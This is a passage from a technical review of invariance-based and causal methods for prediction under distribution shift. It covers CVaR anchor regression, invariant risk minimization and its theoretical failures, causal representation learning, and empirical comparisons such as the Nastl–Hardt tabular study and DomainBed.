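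The analyst therefore has to assume something about the function outside the training range. If its slope never exceeds L in absolute value and its value at exposure 10 is known, its value at 12 is within 2L of that value. Christiansen and colleagues also propose NILE, a method that uses instrumental variables to fit a nonlinear function within the training range and extends it as a straight line beyond that range. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) tries to extend the robustness of anchor regression to nonlinear models by learning a representation of the predictors. This approach also requires assumptions about the learned features.

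### Rare but large shifts

As noted earlier, the anchor penalty gives small groups little weight by default, even if their shifts are large. Londschien proposes replacing its average over environments with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over only the worst environments. If q is the fraction of environments that count as worst, CVaR anchor regression minimizes

average variance within environments + γ · average squared mean residual in the worst fraction q.

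Which environments are worst depends on the rule. Setting q = 1 gives ordinary anchor regression.

In one of Londschien's examples, 90% of the training data come from environments that shift X₁ by 1 unit in either direction, and 10% come from environments that shift X₂ by 3 units. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for both predictors, so ordinary anchor regression treats them alike. To cover the rare shift, it has to use γ = 10 and so also protect against 3-unit shifts in X₁. With q = 0.1, CVaR anchor regression covers the rare shift at γ = 1.

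In this example, Y = H₁ + H₂ plus noise, and each predictor equals its own hidden confounder plus the shift and noise. The hidden confounders and the predictors' noise have variance 1, while the noise in Y has variance 2 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones. The resulting errors are:

| Rule | Coefficients | Error in common environments | Error in rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|
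| OLS (γ = 1) | 0.34, 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 4 | 0.18, 0.18 | 3.45 | 2.70 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09, 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, q = 0.1 | 0.41, 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The CVaR rule uses X₁ more than X₂ because X₁ never shifts by much. It has about the same error as anchor regression with γ = 4 in the common environments and a smaller error in the rare ones.

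Londschien proves that the objective again equals a worst-case risk. Each way of concentrating on a fraction q of the training distribution gives a set of shifts that ordinary anchor regression would protect against, and CVaR anchor regression protects against all of these sets together. None of the sets includes a shift in a direction that was absent from training, so the method would not help with the second pollutant.

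Group distributionally robust optimization, a common alternative, minimizes the total error in the environment where that error is largest. If one hospital has noisier measurements, its error may be the largest even when its mean residual is zero, so the method concentrates on that hospital. CVaR anchor regression avoids this in principle because it reweights only the mean residuals, although noisy means in small groups remain a problem.

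The new method has no advantage if shifts follow a normal distribution. In that case, choosing q = 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying γ by about 4.4 in ordinary anchor regression, but the estimates vary more from sample to sample. The new method helps when the large shifts are in different directions from the common ones.

Londschien also tested the method on New York taxi fares. The training data were about six million trips from July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as environments, and the test data were trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering q and γ together reduced the average error in the worst 10% of zones while keeping the overall error similar. This held for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, although the theorem covers only the linear ones. The comparison matched models by their overall error in April, so it shows that better settings existed, but not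 that an analyst could have found them from the July data.

### Environments made by reweighting one dataset

All of these methods need environments or an anchor. Yang and colleagues study the case of a single dataset with no environment labels. They assume that Y = g₀(X) + ε, where g₀ is the causal prediction function and the noise ε is independent of g₀(X). Under this assumption, g₀ has the same expected squared error whether its prediction is high or low.

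The method turns this property into a penalty:

1. Take a candidate rule and sort the observations by the value it predicts.
2. For each threshold, give weight only to the observations with predictions below it. This creates a synthetic environment.
3. Compare the rule's error in that environment with its overall error.
4. Square the differences, giving less weight to environments with few observations, and average over thresholds.

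The objective is the squared error plus λ times this penalty. Yang and colleagues prove that it equals a worst-case risk over reweightings of the data, which penalizes larger reweightings, but less strongly as λ grows. Some of these reweightings use negative weights. If only nonnegative weights are allowed, the objective is still an upper bound on the worst-case risk.

Reweighting by the prediction never changes the distribution of Y given X. The worst-case result therefore doesn't cover a recalibrated assay, which changes what a given marker reading means. Protecting against such a change depends on recovering the causal function, which also requires that every rule with constant error across its predictions be uncorrelated with ε. The analyst cannot test this condition with one dataset.

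The condition fails in the original hospital model if all the noise is Gaussian. The residual of the OLS rule, with coefficients (0.5, 0.5), is then independent of its prediction, so the penalty is zero. OLS also minimizes the squared error, so the method selects this rule, which relies on the marker, at every λ.

Yang and colleagues therefore used noise with two separate peaks in their linear simulation. The target was Y = 2X₁ + ε, and X₂ was an effect of Y. An anchor with values −1, 0 and 1 shifted X₂ slightly. For the test data, they changed the equation for X₂ in three ways, two of which reversed the sign of the relation between X₂ and Y. The table gives the largest of the three test errors, averaged over 100 runs.

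| Method | Worst test error |
|---|---|
| OLS | 13.85 |
| DRIG | 12.68 |
| Anchor regression | 6.56 |
| Synthetic environments, anchor ignored | 4.22 |
| Synthetic environments within each anchor value | 4.11 |
| DRIG plus synthetic environments within each anchor value | 4.11 |
| Causal rule | about 4.01 |

The design suits the new method because the noise has the kind of shape the method requires and the anchor's effect is weak. With unlimited data, anchor regression would also converge to the causal rule as γ grew, because the anchor moves only X₂. The anchor value of 0 provides an unshifted reference, so DRIG and anchor regression have the same population objective. The large gap between them must therefore come from sampling noise or from how the experiment fitted and tuned them, rather than from the shifts they are designed to cover.

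A second comparison used single-cell data from experiments that suppressed individual genes. The task was to predict the activity of one gene from nine others. Of the experiments that suppressed genes other than these ten, the test used the 50 that OLS trained on ordinary cells predicted worst. The table gives the largest error over the 50 experiments, averaged over 20 random draws of the training data.

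| Suppression experiments in training | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.113 | 1.113 | 0.939 | 0.821 |
| Anchor regression | n/a | 1.042 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| DRIG | n/a | 0.993 | 0.705 | 0.688 |
| Synthetic environments | 0.741 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.729 |
| DRIG plus synthetic environments | n/a | 0.721 | 0.671 | 0.677 |

Synthetic environments help most when the analyst has few real ones. With five or more real environments, DRIG alone does better than synthetic environments, and combining the two does slightly better still. DRIG also beats anchor regression throughout, as we would expect if suppressing a gene changes variances as well as means.

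In both comparisons, Yang and colleagues chose each method's penalty by its error on the test data, so the tables show each method's best result among the settings tried. They have no rule for choosing λ from training data. With ordinary cells alone, in every draw the best λ was the largest value they tried, so larger values might have done better. In a nonlinear simulation, where a small neural network received inputs mixing a cause and an effect of Y, very large values of λ moved the fitted function away from the causal one. The worst test error in that simulation fell from 5.01 without the penalty to 2.30 at the best λ, compared with about 1 for the causal function.

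## Why the guarantees fail for learned features

The guarantees for ICP and anchor regression concern predictors that someone has already defined and measured, such as exposure or a blood marker. An image classifier receives thousands of pixels, and any quantity with a stable relation to the label is a function of many pixels that the network has to learn. Researchers have tried to learn such features by requiring invariance across environments during training. This setting lacks most of the conditions that the earlier proofs rely on, and some of the failures occur even with two inputs and unlimited data.

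### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. A network trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary method of minimizing average loss on the pooled data, can therefore learn to classify the landscape and then misclassify a cow on a beach. But if pasture appears behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another, the difference shows that the background is an unreliable sign of the animal.

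Arjovsky and colleagues have three objections to using ICP here. It assumes meaningful causal relations among the observed variables, which pixels do not have. The original version is linear, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. IRM keeps ICP's environments and its view of invariance as a mark of causation, but replaces the choice of a subset with learned features. A network φ turns the input into features, and a final predictor w turns the features into a prediction. With R_e as the expected loss in environment e, IRM solves

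minimize Σ R_e(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to w having the smallest R_e of all predictors on φ, in every training environment e.

The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimization. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalizing the distance between w and the best predictor in each environment. This works badly because, if the features include the marker multiplied by a small number c, the best predictor offsets the scaling by giving that feature a weight proportional to 1/c. The penalty rises as c shrinks and drops suddenly when c reaches zero, so gradual training would not find the solution.

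The version they use in practice, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and lets the network produce the whole prediction f(X). It minimizes

Σ [R_e(f) + λ·(derivative of R_e(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)²],

where λ is a penalty weight. The derivative is zero if rescaling the predictions would not reduce the loss in that environment. For squared error it equals −2E[f(X)·(Y − f(X))], so the penalty checks only that the average product of the prediction and the residual is zero. EILLS, the earlier penalty method, checks this product for every selected predictor.

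With data from hospitals A and E, whose marker assays differ in precision, the only linear rules with zero penalty are the causal rule and the rule that always predicts zero, so IRM selects the causal rule. With hospitals A and B, the rule with coefficients (0.5, 0.5) also has zero penalty and is more accurate than the causal rule, so IRM uses the marker, as EILLS does.

### Three requirements called invariance

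ICP, IRM and anchor regression each use a different requirement:

- **ICP:** the distribution of Y given the predictors in S is the same in every environment.
- **IRM:** the same predictor on the features is best in every environment. For squared error, this means that the average of Y given the features is the same wherever the environments overlap.
- **Anchor regression:** the residual is uncorrelated with the anchor, which in general requires a large γ.

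If the anchor labels the environments and the loss is squared error, each requirement implies the next. If the distribution of Y given the features is the same in every environment, so is its mean, which is the best predictor. If one predictor is best in every environment, its mean residual is zero in each, so the residual is uncorrelated with the environment label. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the hospital examples show.

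| Predictor and environments | ICP's requirement | IRM's requirement | Anchor regression's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, hospitals A and B | met | met | met |
| Exposure, two hospitals with different noise in Y | not met | met | met |
| Marker, hospitals A and B | not met | not met | met |

Arjovsky and colleagues chose the weaker requirement deliberately. In their main example, the noise in Y varies between environments, so ICP rejects the true cause, even though the best predictor based on that cause stays the same. However, more predictors that are not causes can meet the weaker requirement, and ICP's guarantee does not apply when only that requirement has been checked.

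### A learned feature that passes

Suppose Y is 1 or −1, equally often, and causes two measurements:

Z = Yμ + noise,

where Z = (Z₁, Z₂) and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. The vector μ is (2, 1) in the first training environment and (1, 2) in the second.

ICP returns the empty set in this example, which is correct because neither measurement causes Y. The log-odds of Y = 1 given Z₁ alone are 4Z₁ in the first environment and 2Z₁ in the second, so {Z₁} fails the invariance test, and {Z₂} fails in the same way. Given both measurements, the log-odds are 4Z₁ + 2Z₂ in the first environment and 2Z₁ + 4Z₂ in the second, so {Z₁, Z₂} fails too. The empty set passes because Y has the same distribution in both environments.

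A network can add the two measurements. Given Y, the sum s = Z₁ + Z₂ has mean Y(μ₁ + μ₂) and variance 2, so the log-odds of Y = 1 are (μ₁ + μ₂)s.

| Environment | μ | Log-odds given s | Accuracy of the sign of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | (2, 1) | 3s | 98.3% |
| Second training environment | (1, 2) | 3s | 98.3% |
| Possible third environment | (1, 1) | 2s | 92.1% |
| Test environment | (−1, −1) | −2s | 7.9% |

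The sum meets even ICP's requirement exactly in the two training environments, so no test on data from them could reject it except by chance. At test time, its prediction is wrong more than nine times in ten. ERM would have learned the same rule, because the symmetry of the two environments makes the pooled log-odds given both measurements equal to 3(Z₁ + Z₂). This rule has the lowest possible training loss and satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM returns it too.

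In a third environment with μ = (1, 1), the sum fails the invariance test because the log-odds are 2s instead of 3s. No other weighted sum of the measurements passes in all three environments, but a network is not restricted to weighted sums. It could use a feature that equals the sign of s when s lies between −5 and 5, and the opposite sign otherwise. This feature agrees with Y 90.4% of the time in each of the three environments, with differences below one in a million, but only 9.6% of the time in the test environment. Reversing the prediction for extreme values does not help recognize Y, but it lowers the accuracy in the first two environments to match the third.

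Adding environments does not remove this problem. For a symmetric two-valued feature like this one, each new environment adds one equation, which requires the feature to be as accurate there as in the other environments. An unrestricted function can satisfy any finite number of these equations, though the feature may become less accurate as they accumulate. Only a special environment, such as one whose μ is exactly the opposite of another's, rules out every such feature.

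### How many environments are enough

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a general version of this model. The label Y has the same frequency in every environment. Some hidden features, called invariant, have the same distribution given Y in every environment. The others, called environmental, have Gaussian distributions whose means and variances can change between environments. The classifier's input is an unknown one-to-one function of all these features.

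If this function and the network's features are both linear, IRM's success depends on whether the number of training environments, E, exceeds the number of environmental features, d. If E is greater than d, then apart from degenerate cases, every useful solution that satisfies IRM's constraint does not use the environmental features. If E is at most d and the environments' means are linearly independent, some solution that satisfies the constraint uses the environmental features and has lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. IRM then selects a wrong solution even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

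The proof of the second part generalizes Z₁ + Z₂ to a weighted sum of the environmental features. Let μ_e be the mean of these features given Y = 1 in environment e, and σ_e² their variance. We look for weights p such that p·μ_e/σ_e² is the same in every environment, because the best coefficient on the weighted sum is then the same too. This gives one equation per environment and one unknown per feature, so a solution exists as long as there are at least as many features as environments. In the example, p = (1, 1) is a solution.

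IRM still fails when we add an invariant feature. Let Z₃ = Y + noise in every environment, where the noise again has variance 1. Z₃ alone gives 84.1% accuracy everywhere. With the two original training environments, IRM uses the log-odds 3(Z₁ + Z₂) + 2Z₃, which gives 99.0% accuracy in training and 19.7% in the test environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a more demanding condition for linear models. Their theorem requires about D − r + D/r sufficiently different environments, where D is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the features. For 1,000 input dimensions and features of rank ten, that is 1,090 environments. They called the result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments, and said they could not prove a nonlinear counterpart.

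Rosenfeld and colleagues show why a nonlinear counterpart would be hard to obtain. They draw a ball around the mean of each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's data. Inside the balls, their classifier uses only the invariant features, and outside them it uses all features, as ERM would. For one choice of radius, the share of training data outside the balls is at most exp(−d/8), where d is the number of environmental features. This is about four in a million when d = 100. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so the classifier looks almost perfectly invariant.

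If a new environment's mean is far from all the training means, almost every input falls outside the balls and the classifier behaves like ERM. If the relation between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the classifier is wrong on nearly every input. Detecting this defect from the data requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with d.

This proof shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training would find it. A network might well learn something simpler. But a guarantee for IRM would have to exclude such solutions, and neither the objective nor a realistic amount of data does so. The construction also relies on environments that are far apart. It would fail if the training environments covered the whole range of possible ones, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM should then do about as well as IRM.

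### The gap between IRM and its penalty

IRMv1 can also fail where exact IRM succeeds. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simplified form of Colored MNIST, the main image experiment of Arjovsky and colleagues. In the original experiment, the label depends on whether a handwritten digit is below five, with 25% of labels flipped at random. The colour of the image disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment. IRMv1 was 67% accurate in the test environment, compared with 17% for ERM and at most 75% for a rule that ignores colour.

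Kamath and colleagues reduce each image to two values, a digit D and a colour C, each either 1 or −1. Suppose D disagrees with the label Y 10% of the time in every environment, and C disagrees with Y 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Exact IRM predicts 0.8·D and ignores colour.

To see what the penalty allows, consider rules that predict u·D when the colour matches the digit and v·D when it does not. If the colour is wrong with probability q, the penalty is zero when

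(0.9 − 0.8q)u² + (0.1 + 0.8q)v² = (0.9 − q)u + (q − 0.1)v.

Both sides are linear in q, so a rule that satisfies the equation for two values of q satisfies it for all of them. Equating the coefficients of q gives either u = v or u + v = 1.25. The first case gives the digit rule (u = v = 0.8) and the rule that always predicts zero. The second gives two more solutions, one of which has u = 0.96 and v = 0.29, so its prediction depends on colour.

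In training, this rule has mean squared errors of 0.30 and 0.33, against 0.36 for the digit rule, so with a large λ the penalized method selects it. When the colour is wrong 90% of the time, its error rises to 0.76, while the digit rule's stays at 0.36 and ERM's is about 0.6. The penalty has made the predictor depend more on colour than it would under ERM. Adding environments with similar values of q doesn't help, because the colour rule has zero penalty in all of them.

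The extra solutions exist only if the digit predicts the wrong label less than about 15% of the time. The original experiment happened to use 25%, so they did not arise. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured images with the new error rates, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM. The two had about the same test error, although the calculation predicts a larger one for IRMv1. A network that processed colour and shape separately gave results closer to the prediction.

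When several predictors are invariant, exact IRM can also fail to select the one with the lowest worst-case error. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, one predictor has a mean squared error of 0.94 in every possible environment, while the error of a second ranges from 0.91 to 1.00. Both are invariant because the best prediction given each one's input does not change across environments. If the second predictor has the lower error in all the training environments, IRM selects it, although its worst-case error is higher.

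Kamath and colleagues also describe a setting in which exact IRM succeeds. There are finitely many possible inputs and labels, a few numbers describe each environment, and the probabilities of all inputs and labels are analytic functions of those numbers. An analytic function's values in a small region determine it everywhere. In this setting, almost any two training environments are enough for exact IRM to find only predictors that are invariant across the whole family of environments. If the probabilities are only continuous functions of those numbers, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. An analyst who has images from three hospitals has no obvious way to tell which case applies.

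### What the earlier guarantees relied on

ICP's coverage theorem is about whether named variables belong to the true causal set. A learned feature can combine a cause with an effect, or two effects as in Z₁ + Z₂, and then it is unclear what membership would mean. By contrast, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that when the variables are given, a base environment and two others can identify the entire causal graph, however many variables it contains and even if the relations are nonlinear.

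Their proof compares how the log-density of the data changes with each variable in different environments. The equations are the same in every environment, so for a variable that causes none of the others, taking the ratio of two differences between environments cancels the equations' influence. The ratio then depends only on that variable's own noise and is independent of all the other variables, which reveals the variable's place in the causal order. The result requires that there are no hidden common causes, that the noise terms can be recovered from the variables, and that every variable's noise changes between environments. By contrast, for Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear features, three environments are enough for only two environmental features.

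ICP's guarantee also depends on intersecting the accepted sets from a finite list that includes the true set. The invariant features a network can compute do not form such a list, and in the example they include both Z₁ + Z₂ and a constant, which have no information in common. An intersection would be useless for prediction, so IRM instead selects the most accurate candidate, and the coverage proof does not apply to that choice.

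IRMv1 also lacks a controlled error rate. ICP accepts or rejects a set at a level α, but IRMv1 only computes a penalty, which in a finite sample is almost never exactly zero for any useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling error by changing the error rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point. With the exact rates, the method found the digit rule. With the altered rates, its solution approached a predictor that always returns zero as λ grew. A smaller λ can avoid this, but they know of no principled way to choose it. An analyst could test the finished feature for invariance on fresh data, at a known level. This would catch features that failed to become invariant, but it would correctly accept Z₁ + Z₂, which is invariant in the training environments.

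Anchor regression relies on shifts in known directions. In the example, μ differs between the training environments only along the direction (1, −1), which leaves the sum unchanged, and the test environment moves it along (1, 1). The anchor regression theorem would not cover a change in μ anyway, because μ is a coefficient. But an analyst with two named measurements could at least notice that they had never weakened together. With images, the analyst sees pixels and the network's features, and neither shows how the underlying scene varies in the training data.

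IRM's requirement compares environments only where their features overlap. Suppose each hospital's scanner leaves a faint mark on its images. The network can then identify each image's hospital, and the best prediction for an image in the pooled data is also the best prediction within its hospital. The ERM solution therefore satisfies IRM's constraint exactly, however much it relies on the mark. Real images often contain such marks, so this example is more realistic than the earlier argument about conditional independence tests, which hid the hospital in a distant digit of exposure. Colored MNIST avoids the problem because the same kinds of image appear in both training environments.

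The causal guarantees apply when the predictors cause the target. Arjovsky and colleagues use an imagined conversation between two students to discuss whether this holds for images. One student argues that people label images by looking at the pixels, so the image causes the label. If annotators behave the same way everywhere, the relation between image and label is stable, and ERM can succeed without invariance. The other student gives the example of an X-ray labelled from a biopsy, where the tumour causes both the image and the biopsy result, so the image does not cause the label.

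In cases like the second, the features contain no causes of Y, so ICP should return the empty set. As with handwriting, the relation between features and label also changes with the frequency of Y. For Z₃, the log-odds of Y = 1 are 2Z₃ when both labels are equally frequent, but 2Z₃ − 2.2 when 10% of cases are positive. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by keeping the frequency of Y fixed. An alternative for such problems is to require the features to have the same distribution given Y in every environment. This requirement can hold even when the frequency of Y changes, but Z₁ + Z₂ also meets it.

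### The reply from causal representation learning

Causal representation learning aims to recover the missing variables from the observed data X. It models X as an unknown function of a few latent (hidden) variables that are causally related to one another. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which unlimited data would determine these variables, usually up to harmless changes such as relabeling or rescaling.

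Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, connect identifiability to a prediction task. An observed action A, such as a dose, shifts the latent variables Z, and the analyst wants to predict the average outcome for an action outside the range in the training data. Their model is

Z = MA + V

X = g(Z)

Y = ℓ(Z) + U,

where M is an unknown matrix and g and ℓ are unknown functions. A is independent of the noise, but U and V may depend on each other, so hidden confounding is allowed. The method has two stages:

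1. Train an encoder to compress X into features from which a decoder can reconstruct it, with a penalty that makes the average of the features a linear function of A. Under the model's assumptions, the features then equal Z up to an affine transformation, meaning an invertible linear map plus a constant.
2. Regress the features on A. The residual plays the role of V. Then regress Y on the features and this residual together, as a sum of two functions, which separates the effect of Z from the confounding.

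Suppose Z = A + V and Y = Z² + V, with A between −1 and 1 in training and V standard normal. The average outcome at A = 3 is 3² + 1 = 10, but a regression of Y on A has no data near 3. If the encoder produces 2Z + 5 instead of Z, regressing the feature on A gives 2A + 5 with residual 2V. Regressing Y on the feature and this residual then recovers the feature's effect as ((feature − 5)/2)². At A = 3 the feature is 11 + 2V, so the unknown scale and constant cancel and the average is E[(3 + V)²] = 10.

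This extrapolation works because V can take any value, so the training data contain some examples of every value of Z, though there may be very few. If A is spread evenly between −1 and 1, only about 0.4% of training observations have Z above 3, compared with half of observations at A = 3.

The other assumptions are also strong. The action must affect the latent variables linearly, X must be a noiseless one-to-one function of Z, and there must be at least as many action variables as latent variables. The actions must also vary over a continuous range, so the action can't be a label for a handful of hospitals. Saengkyongam and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with two, four and ten latent variables. It predicted the effects of new actions far better than a neural network that regressed Y on A, and about as well as a version given the true latent variables. The theorem provides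 something like anchor regression's known shift directions when X is nonlinear in Z, but the analyst has to know the new action to make a prediction.

More recent work tries to recover the latent causal graph itself. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) allow X to be an almost arbitrary smooth, invertible function of the latent variables. The environments may change several latent mechanisms at once, without anyone knowing which ones. But the latent equations must have a special form, such as a nonlinear function of the parents plus Gaussian noise. The log-density is then quadratic in any latent variable that causes no others, so certain third derivatives are zero, and these zeros can be used to find the direction of causation.

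The environments must also differ in enough independent ways for these derivatives to identify the variables. For two latent variables, one of which causes the other, the conditions require at least eight environments. For ten latent variables in a causal chain, the simpler of the two conditions alone requires 30. Even then, Ng and colleagues recover each variable only up to a mixture with some of its parents. A latent variable with no effects can be mixed with all of its parents, so the corresponding feature may combine an effect with its causes. Their evidence beyond the proofs comes from simulations.

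Stronger assumptions reduce the number of environments needed. In *Beyond identifiability* (2026), Lee, Jin and Aragam assume that X is a linear function of the latent variables and that the equations relating the latent variables to each other are also linear. The required number of environments then grows only logarithmically with the number of latent variables. The interventions must fix variables at constant values, and for every pair of latent variables, some environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Thirteen suitably chosen environments can meet this pairwise condition for 1,000 latent variables. The analyst also needs an environment without interventions, and data in which the noise of different variables changes by different factors.

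Lee and colleagues also bound the estimation error in finite samples, which most identifiability results do not. They say even basic questions about estimation in this field are poorly understood, including for linear models. Estimation error matters if ICP is run on recovered latent variables. Suppose a network recovers exposure with an error of variance 0.1 in two hospitals where the true exposure has variances of 1 and 4. The slope of inflammation on the recovered variable is then 0.91 in the first hospital and 0.98 in the second. With enough patients, an invariance test would reject the true cause, and the coverage theorem's guarantee would no longer hold.

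## Tests of invariant predictors on real distribution shifts

Tests on real data are needed because a method may work well without a guarantee, and the shifts that a guarantee covers may rarely happen. Researchers have compared causal and invariance-trained predictors with ordinary ones on data from new places, groups of people and styles of image. The ordinary predictors have usually done at least as well. How much this counts against invariance depends on how the new environments differed from the old ones.

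### Causal features in sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared predictors that use only causal features with ones that use every available feature. Their 16 classification tasks include predicting income, voting, diabetes and hospital readmission. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with natural differences between environments.

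They sorted the features by hand, after consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider group, called arguably causal, also includes features that plausibly affect the target and features that may both affect it and be affected by it. When the target is diabetes, education and former smoking are causal, and obesity is arguably causal. High blood pressure is in neither group, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

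| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, neural networks and other models. They tried 50 settings per method and chose among them by accuracy on validation data from the training environments. Models with all features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error, both in the training environments and in the new one. Models with the arguably causal features likewise did at least as well in every task as models with the smaller causal group.

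The size of the difference varied by task. For diabetes, accuracy was about 87% to 88% in the training environments and 82% to 84% in the new one, both for every group of features and for always predicting the majority label. For income, accuracy ranged from about 70% to over 80% in training and from about 60% to 80% in the new environment. In seven tasks, the models with causal features did little more than predict the majority label.

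In seven tasks, causal predictors lost significantly more accuracy in a new environment than models that used all features. They lost less only for hospital mortality, where they predicted the majority label. Five tasks had features that were effects of the target. Adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five, although in two of them the effects alone did extremely badly there.

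Eight tasks had enough training environments to test algorithms that search for invariance. On these tasks, neither IRM nor any of four related methods improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. ICP returned at least one predictor in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results.

### Were the causal features invariant?

Causal coefficients minimize worst-case risk only if the predictors include all the parents of Y and Y's equation stays the same across environments. Nastl and Hardt's strict definition of a cause makes the first condition unlikely, because it leaves out any parent that Y might also affect. As with ICP's output, a set of true causes that omits a parent need not be invariant. The second condition is also doubtful. In the diabetes task, the environments are racial groups, so the condition requires race to affect diagnosis only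 through the 25 measured features.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's relation with the target changed between environments. Nastl and Hardt had classified many of the features with the largest changes as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task. The relation hardly changed for many features they had labelled non-causal. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that hidden confounders were present.

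That conclusion is plausible but slightly too strong, because it rests on measurements of one feature at a time. In the earlier example with traffic and exposure, the slope of inflammation on exposure alone fell from 1.5 to 1.2 between hospitals, even though the two causes together were an invariant set. Testing the labels properly would require checking whether the target's distribution given all the supposed causes stayed the same.

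Nastl and Hardt tested whether mistakes in their labels could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost none of the resulting models significantly outperformed the model with all features. The exceptions came from a task that predicts whether students answer questions correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested helped, even though that skill is clearly a cause. For childhood lead exposure, 500 draws are close to a complete search because 7 features have only 128 possible subsets, but the 25 features in the diabetes task have over 33 million, so 500 draws could easily miss a better one. Trying different subsets also can't make up for causes that were never measured.

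### Why moderate shifts favour all features

Even perfect causal labels would not make the causal predictor best in every new environment. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which the target is

Y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. The predictor with all features did better when s stayed at 1, and the causal predictor did better when s became −1.

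Suppose r is a single feature, independent of x, and that the variance of r, its training coefficient and the noise variance all equal 1. With unlimited data, the predictor with all features has squared error 1 + (1 − s)² in the new environment, and the causal predictor has 1 + s². These errors are 1 and 2 if nothing changes (s = 1), and 5 and 2 if the relation reverses (s = −1). They are equal at s = 0.5, so leaving out the non-causal feature reduces the error only if its coefficient falls below half its training value. The simulation is a somewhat awkward model of a non-causal feature, since r appears in the equation that generates Y, but the earlier marker example also has a point where the two errors are equal.

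Nastl and Hardt suggest a further reason for their result. If environments differ only in how common each combination of feature values is, the best classifier on all features is the same in every environment, and a flexible model with enough data will come close to it. This argument assumes that the distribution of the target given the features is the same in every environment. When it isn't, the best prediction can change. For example, if 60% of people with some combination of features are positive in training, and positives become half as common relative to negatives, the share falls to 43% and the best prediction changes from positive to negative.

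The study is therefore strong evidence against the common advice to keep the features that experts believe are causal and drop the rest. It is much weaker evidence about the theorems, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. They put the burden of proof on advocates of causal methods to find real datasets where the methods succeed. That seems reasonable, since an analyst with one of these 16 tables would have lost accuracy by following the advice.

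### When the new environment supplies a few labels

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ERM often beats invariant predictors on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually do not reveal which features are invariant, and invariant features may predict poorly in the target environment. A small labelled sample from the target environment can help with both problems.

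In one example, an analyst predicts skin cancer in a new population with different skin tones. One symptom changes with skin tone, and another may too. One candidate rule uses only the causes of skin cancer, and the other also uses the second symptom. The analyst fits both rules to the large training dataset and uses labels from the new population only to combine them or choose between them.

For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues show that the analyst can match the better candidate if the gap between the candidates' errors in the new environment is at least of the order of

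log(number of candidates) / number of new labels.

This also requires a large enough training dataset and limits on how much the predictors' distribution shifts. Ordinary cross-validation may need a much larger gap, on the order of 1/√n for n labels. With 400 labels, the two thresholds are 0.0025 and 0.05, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

Below the smaller threshold, no algorithm can reliably pick the better candidate, but a wrong choice then does little harm because the candidates have nearly the same error. Larger shifts produce larger gaps between the candidates' errors, so causal knowledge saves the most labels when the new environment is very different. The analyst must then also compare the result with a model trained only on the new labels. With enough new labels, such a model makes the original training data unnecessary, as happened with local patients in the intensive-care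 study.

### DomainBed

The best-known comparison for deep networks is DomainBed, from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Domain generalization is the machine-learning term for predicting in environments not seen in training. The first version had seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including IRM and ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time, tried 20 random settings for each algorithm, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

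They compared three rules for choosing among the settings:

- **Training-environment validation:** take the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-environment-out:** hold out each training environment in turn, and take the setting with the highest average accuracy on the held-out environments.
- **Test-environment validation:** take the setting with the highest accuracy on images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

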